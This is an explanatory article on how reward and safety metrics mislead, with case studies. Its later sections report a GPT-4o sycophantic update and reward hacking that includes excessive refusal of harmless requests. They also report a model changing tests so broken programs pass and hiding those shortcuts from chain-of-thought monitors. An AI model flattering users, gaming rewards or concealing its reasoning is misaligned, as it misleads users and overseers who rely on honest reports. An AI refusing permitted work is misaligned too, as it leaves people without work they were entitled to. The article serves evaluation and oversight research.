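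A very low benchmark score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high one doesn't show that the model will train a better policy than another decent model. In a synthetic experiment in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) also found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's performance. This may be partly because training uses more than the order of the scores. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work that found the result of training also depends on how much a reward model's scores vary among a policy's responses, which accuracy can't measure.

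### What ranks leave out

A quantile score depends on the reference policy and on how we sample from it. If the reference policy gives a 3-point response 60% of the time and a 0-point response 40% of the time, a new response worth 2 points has a quantile score of 0.40. If we sample the same policy at temperature 0.5, it gives the 3-point response 69% of the time, and the new response's score falls to 0.31. Under greedy decoding, the score falls to 0.

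Quantile scores also saturate. If the reference policy's raw scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a response with a raw score of 3 has a quantile score of 0.9987. Increasing the raw score to 5 adds only 0.0013 to the quantile score. In practice, saturation happens sooner, because with 20 reference responses, any response that beats all of them gets a 1. Matrenok and colleagues recommend updating the reference policy when this happens. That restores room for improvement, but scores from before and after the update are no longer on the same scale, just as AlpacaEval's scores changed meaning when its baseline changed.

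A more serious problem is that ranks, like win rates, hide how bad a failure is. Suppose two models each beat a baseline by 1 point on 60% of prompts. On the other 40%, the first loses by 0.1 points and the second by 5. Both have a win rate of 60%, but their average differences from the baseline are

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = +0.56

and

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4.

If the points measure quality correctly, the second model is much worse than the baseline it usually beats. InfAlign's transformation for worst-of-4 gives more weight to low-ranked responses, but it still can't distinguish a prompt whose worst responses are rude from one whose worst responses are dangerous.

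### The argument for cardinal feedback

Ordinal feedback records which response is better, and cardinal feedback also records by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers need cardinal feedback. They prove that no training method using only ordinal comparisons can always select the model its developer would prefer.

The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 writes the better poem. One developer cares more about the medical answer and prefers model 1, while another cares more about the poem and prefers model 2. Both agree on which response to each prompt is better, so their preference data is identical. Any method that selects a model from this data must select the same one for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model.

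Whitfill and Slocum measured the strength of labelers' preferences by asking how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, which reportedly took 6–10% longer than simple choices. Their version of DPO trains the model so that the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards matches the stated amount.

They tested it in three experiments. In the first, labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so it was practical to ask which model they preferred overall. The cardinal method selected a preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. This is the most direct evidence for their argument, though choosing between two models on three prompts is much simpler than training a chatbot.

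In the second, a reward model supplied the labels, and the cardinal method achieved a 50% higher mean reward. But the same reward model also graded the results, so the cardinal method trained on the quantity it was tested on.

The third experiment used the labelers' amounts to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

| | DPO | Cardinal method |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
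| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The cardinal method got about as many pairs right overall. It did better on pairs labelers considered important and worse on matters of style. Its higher win rate on Arena-Hard is weaker evidence, since both models lost nearly every comparison.

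The paper also reports that the cardinal method's implicit rewards predicted new stated amounts with 56% less squared error than DPO's. But DPO's rewards are in log odds, not money, and the paper describes no rescaling before the comparison, so some of the reduction may come from the difference in units.

### Are cardinal ratings comparable?

Researchers have often avoided cardinal feedback because they expected it to be noisy and inconsistent between people. If one labeler would pay $5 to correct a wrong date and another would pay $1, the second may care less about the error or may just have less money. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. Developers use the same fix on reward models, and it has the same weakness here. If one labeler sees mostly dangerous medical errors and another sees mostly clumsy sentences, dividing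 gives both sets of amounts the same spread.

Dividing each labeler's rewards by a different number changes how much each person's judgments count. The proof offered to justify this division shows only that multiplying all rewards by one positive constant doesn't change which model is preferred.

The amounts were also hypothetical, because no labeler paid anything. And the method assumes that an improvement worth $10 matters exactly ten times as much as one worth $1. Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary rating scales because 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as 1 out of 5.

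Using language models as raters doesn't solve the problem either. When Malik and colleagues asked models to rate responses from 1 to 10, the models often gave several responses to the same prompt the same rating, even though only one was correct.

These problems don't refute the proof, because ordinal data lack the information needed to weigh one prompt against another. But a developer can supply some of that information without asking for amounts of money. If people label which responses are dangerous, the developer can report how often each model produces a dangerous response, alongside its win rate. The developer still has to decide how many better poems would make up for one dangerous response.

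## When have such comparisons misled judgements about safety?

In two of the six cases below, people drew conclusions about safety that their evidence didn't support. In one, OpenAI released a model update and withdrew it within days, and in the other, a published study compared two rates that measured different things. In the remaining four cases, the scores could have misled someone, but the researchers noticed the problem themselves or created it on purpose to study it.

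### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model update before releasing it. Results on stored test prompts, including tests of behavior, generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the user results, a decision it later described as "the wrong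 call".

The user results may well have been accurate. People probably did like the new version, at least for a while, but that doesn't show it was good for them. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in a 2025 post of the same title on the company's forum).

The user test also wasn't fully independent of the training reward, because the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT and the test relied partly on the same kind of feedback. Testing more users would have reduced the noise in the result but not the bias in the update's favor.

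OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal and 2 points higher on user feedback:

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user feedback | Flattering answer's lead |
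|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | −0.4 |
| 70% | 30% | −0.1 |
| 60% | 40% | +0.2 |

If two changes each move 10 points of weight to user feedback, the honest answer still scores higher with either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher with both. A developer who tested each change separately would miss the problem.

A direct test for sycophancy could have caught the change. For example, a developer can ask the same factual question twice, with the user stating a different opinion each time, and count how often the model changes its answer to agree. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release process didn't test for it. After the withdrawal, the company said it would add such tests and let behavior problems block a release even when user results look good. Its account includes no scores for either version, so we can't tell how easily a test would have detected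 the change.

### One response or any of many

An attack success rate can mean the chance that one response is harmful or the chance that at least one of many responses is. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published study by Huang and others (not the team behind *ACPO*) mixed the two in a comparison. The study, which examined how decoding settings affect safety, reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for its own method, which varied those settings, and 31% for an older method. Huang's team concluded that their method was more effective.

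They counted one response per prompt for the older method. For their own, they sampled 392 responses per prompt, used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to be harmful, and counted the attempt as successful if a judge agreed that it was harmful. So the 89% is close to the share of prompts for which at least one of 392 responses was harmful.

If each response to a prompt is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful response among K is

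1 − (1 − p)^K.

The term (1 − p)^K is the chance that all K responses are harmless. It shrinks quickly as K grows:

| Chance per response | At least one in 49 | At least one in 392 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 92% | nearly 100% |

A model that gives a harmful response 1% of the time can have an attack success rate of 1% or 98%, depending on how the evaluator counts successes.

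Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Llama 2 chat models and 100 prompts to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the counting. They sampled 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 settings. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful response rose with temperature.

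These results are compatible because a higher temperature spread the harmful responses over more prompts. In this example, the model gives harmful responses to 20 of 100 prompts at a low temperature and occasionally to all of them at a high one:

| | Chance per response, 20 prompts | Chance per response, other 80 prompts | Average for one response | At least one in 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 100% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
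| High temperature | 80% | 5% | 20% | 94% |

A user who asks once faces the same average risk at both temperatures, but someone who saw only the last column would think the higher temperature had made the model almost five times as dangerous.

The published conclusion that the newer method is more effective lacked support, because it relied on comparing one response with the best of 392. The newer method may still be more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues also say that their results partly contradict the earlier study's claim that some settings make models more vulnerable when only one response counts. Their experiment covered only two Llama 2 models.

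The single-response rate describes the risk to an ordinary user, and the any-of-many rate describes what a persistent attacker might get. A team comparing two systems has to use the same rate and the same K for both. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance. If the team also saves the verdict on every response, others can calculate either rate later.

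Counting a prompt as a failure if any one of its many responses is flagged also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, but a judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If the mistakes are independent and the judge checks all 392 responses to each prompt, the model will appear to fail on 98% of prompts. In practice a judge tends to repeat mistakes on similar responses, so the effect would be smaller, but it can still be large.

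Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a comparison of 17 attack methods by Chu and others. Each method had about 50 attempts per prompt, while the baseline, which used the prompts unchanged, had one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline's reported success rate was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts at a high temperature, it reached 83%, close to the 88% reported for the best attack. Those last two figures come from different judges, so we can't tell which is higher, but they suggest that much of the original gap came from the extra attempts.

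That comparison also had flawed prompts. All 160 were supposed to ask for something that providers' policies prohibit. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. The original study had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political uses. If most of the requests were acceptable or borderline, a high compliance rate is weak evidence that the models were unsafe. Reading the prompts before calculating the rate would have revealed the problem.

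### New instructions for raters

In 2022, Anthropic tested Constitutional AI, a method that uses a language model's judgments, guided by written principles, to train another model to be harmless. People compared the models' responses, and Anthropic turned their choices into Elo ratings for harmlessness. These raters had a new instruction to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

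A model can be harmless by refusing to discuss anything sensitive, and under the earlier instructions this evasiveness did not lower its rating. The Constitutional AI paper notes that the harmlessness ratings of models trained on human feedback were much closer together than in Anthropic's earlier work. It suggests that the new instruction probably lowered the rating of the model trained to be both helpful and harmless, and raised that of the model trained only to be helpful.

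Suppose model A gives a safer answer than model B on 40% of prompts, and the two are equally harmless on the other 60%. If raters split the equal cases evenly, A wins 70% of comparisons and leads by 147 Elo points. Now suppose the new instruction leads raters to choose B on a third of the equal cases, because its answers are less evasive, and they still split the rest evenly. A then wins 60% of comparisons and leads by only 70 points, even though neither model has changed.

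Someone who put the two sets of ratings on one chart could conclude that A had become less safe or B safer. The ratings could have misled readers if Anthropic had not pointed out the change. To check whether new instructions affect the ratings, a developer can give the same sample of response pairs to two groups of raters, one with the old instructions and one with the new. Any systematic difference between their verdicts must come from the instructions or the raters, since the responses are the same.

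### DPO training that reduced refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained two chat models with DPO to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

The DPO loss fell during training, as it should. But the models refused less often:

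| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and Razin and colleagues found similar drops on new prompts. The training data rewarded only refusals, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drops.

This happened because of what Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement, in which the preferred responses become less likely even though the training loss falls, as we saw with implicit rewards. The lost probability goes to other responses, which is harmless if they mean much the same as the preferred ones. Here, some of the probability went to answers that complied with unsafe requests.

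The models already refused most of the requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. For those prompts, DPO trained the models to make one refusal more likely than the other, which it could do while making refusals as a whole less likely.

Razin and colleagues showed the same effect with one-word answers. They trained small models on a single prompt to prefer "No" over "Never". In one model with 1 billion parameters, the probability of "No" fell from an average of 85% to 1% at its lowest point, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

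This can happen because of how a language model represents words. The model has a vector for each possible next token and another for the text so far, and a token's logit is the dot product of the two. Training on the pair pushes the second vector in the direction

(vector for "No") − (vector for "Never").

Each token's logit then changes by the dot product of its vector with this direction. If the vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, including their negative meaning, and the remaining direction can point towards "Yes".

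Here is an example with invented two-number vectors, where the first number roughly represents negation. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), and we move the text's vector by that amount:

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 24% |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 5% | 76% |

The log odds of "No" over "Never" have increased by 2. With β = 1 and the starting model as the reference, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13 and the pair is counted as correct in the reward accuracy, even though the model now usually says "Yes".

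For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. For each response, they add up the model's internal vectors at every token. If s_w is the sum for the preferred response and s_l is the sum for the rejected one, the score is

s_w · s_l − |s_w|².

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The team trained models on sets of 512 pairs, and sets with higher scores always caused a larger fall in the preferred responses' log-probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the fall.

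DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them when the training data kept only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Adding a loss term that rewards the model for producing the preferred response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

No published safety claim depended on the falling loss, since the experiment was designed to expose the problem. But a developer who checked only the loss or the reward margin could easily have believed the model was getting safer. The chosen reward would have been a warning sign, because it falls as the preferred refusals lose probability, but it isn't enough on its own, since it also falls in runs where displacement does no harm. The reliable check is to sample new responses to unsafe requests from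 several checkpoints and count the refusals.

### Rewards that favored refusing too much

A safety reward can also fail in the opposite direction. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models that read images and text. Given a picture and a question, a model should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones.

The team compared three automatic rewards. The first, "outcome-only", looked at the form of the response and strongly favored refusals. The second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added a keyword check for details from the image and penalized invented ones. The held-out scorer was a much larger Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. It compared each response from the trained model with one from the same model before reinforcement learning.

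With the outcome-only reward, the smallest model's training reward kept rising while the judge's scores fell. By the end, its responses were on average 0.98 points worse than before on a 10-point scale. The judge also decided whether each response exploited the reward instead of doing the task:

| Model size | Outcome-only | With answer keywords | With answer and image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
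| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models exploited the rewards less, but with the outcome-only reward, even the largest model gave a worse response than before training on 54.9% of questions. Adding image keywords to the reward gave worse results than using answer keywords alone, probably because a model could get the extra reward by mentioning objects without analysing the image properly.

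Much of the damage came from refusing harmless requests. A safety test with only risky requests would not have measured this and could have shown an improvement. More refusals often meant a worse model here, whereas the model in Razin and colleagues' experiment became less safe as it refused less. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer reports it separately for risky and harmless requests.

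An average score can rise even when some responses get worse. With answer keywords, the largest model's responses improved by 0.22 points on average, but 26.4% of them were worse than before. Anyone using the average to approve the model should also check whether the worse responses include dangerous answers.

Yao and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning methods under a deliberately bad reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal and −1 for anything else. With the smallest model, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. Across the model sizes tested, the judge classified 67% to 68% of RLOO's responses as exploiting the reward, compared with 48% to 53% of GRPO's. Ranking the methods by how quickly their reward rose would therefore have favoured RLOO, even though it exploited the bad reward more often than GRPO did.

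To argue that training creates new failures, the team looked only at questions where training had raised the reward. In several settings, exploitation was more common on these questions than across all questions. This shows that the reward gains were concentrated on bad responses, but the model may already have failed on some of those questions before training. A direct measure of new failures would count the questions where the model did well before training and exploited the reward afterwards.

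The study also includes a test on charts, where the reward depended only on the format of the answer. The reward became 4.7 times as large, while accuracy became only 1.1 times as large. Accuracy improved much less than the increase in reward would imply, but the ratio 4.7 depends on where the reward scale has its zero, as with temperatures in Celsius.

Yao and colleagues built these rewards to study how they fail, so this is another case where the training metric could have misled a developer. The held-out judge's scores revealed the problem, but the judge belongs to the same model family as the trained models, and the team didn't check its verdicts against a large set of human ratings. The exact rates of exploitation are therefore less certain than the finding that the reward and the judge's scores moved in opposite directions.

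### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text for signs of misbehavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as changing a test so that a broken program passes it, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the rate of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

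These are monitoring rates, not reward scores, but the same problem affects them. A monitor that reads the reasoning can see a shortcut only if the model mentions it, so

observed rate = rate of shortcuts × share that the model mentions.

The observed rate of shortcuts falls if the model takes fewer of them or stops mentioning them in its reasoning. Once a penalty applies to the reasoning, training can produce either change. The monitor is then no longer a held-out scorer, because the run has optimized the text it scores.

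We can't tell from the 61% fall how much the total number of shortcuts changed. If 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of all shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts before, there were about 54 after, a fall of 46%. The model mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 35 of the later 54, so hidden shortcuts rose from 11 to about 20. But if the percentages are shares of all tasks, the total could have risen. For instance, if the model had openly taken shortcuts on 20% of tasks before, that would have fallen to 8%, but the total including hidden shortcuts would have risen from 31% to 44%.

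Google itself reported the problem, as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The metric could have misled Google if the company had relied only on the reasoning. To find the hidden shortcuts, a developer needs a check that doesn't depend on the model disclosing them, such as inspecting its actions or running tests the model can't see or change. The developer can then compare these shortcuts with those mentioned in the reasoning.

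In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi argues that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehavior, because the model will learn to hide the misbehavior. The post discusses OpenAI research in which models under enough training pressure learned to conceal their intentions in their reasoning. The problem could grow as training scales up. OpenAI's paper, *CoT Monitoring*, reports anecdotally that agents given more reinforcement learning found more complex exploits that were harder to detect.

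The same kind of accident has happened elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. It was at least the second such incident at the company. Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on monitoring the model's reasoning, so the accident didn't undermine its main safety claims. It would matter more for a developer whose case for releasing a model depended on finding nothing suspicious in the reasoning. That developer would first need to check which parts of the model's output each reward and penalty applied to during training.
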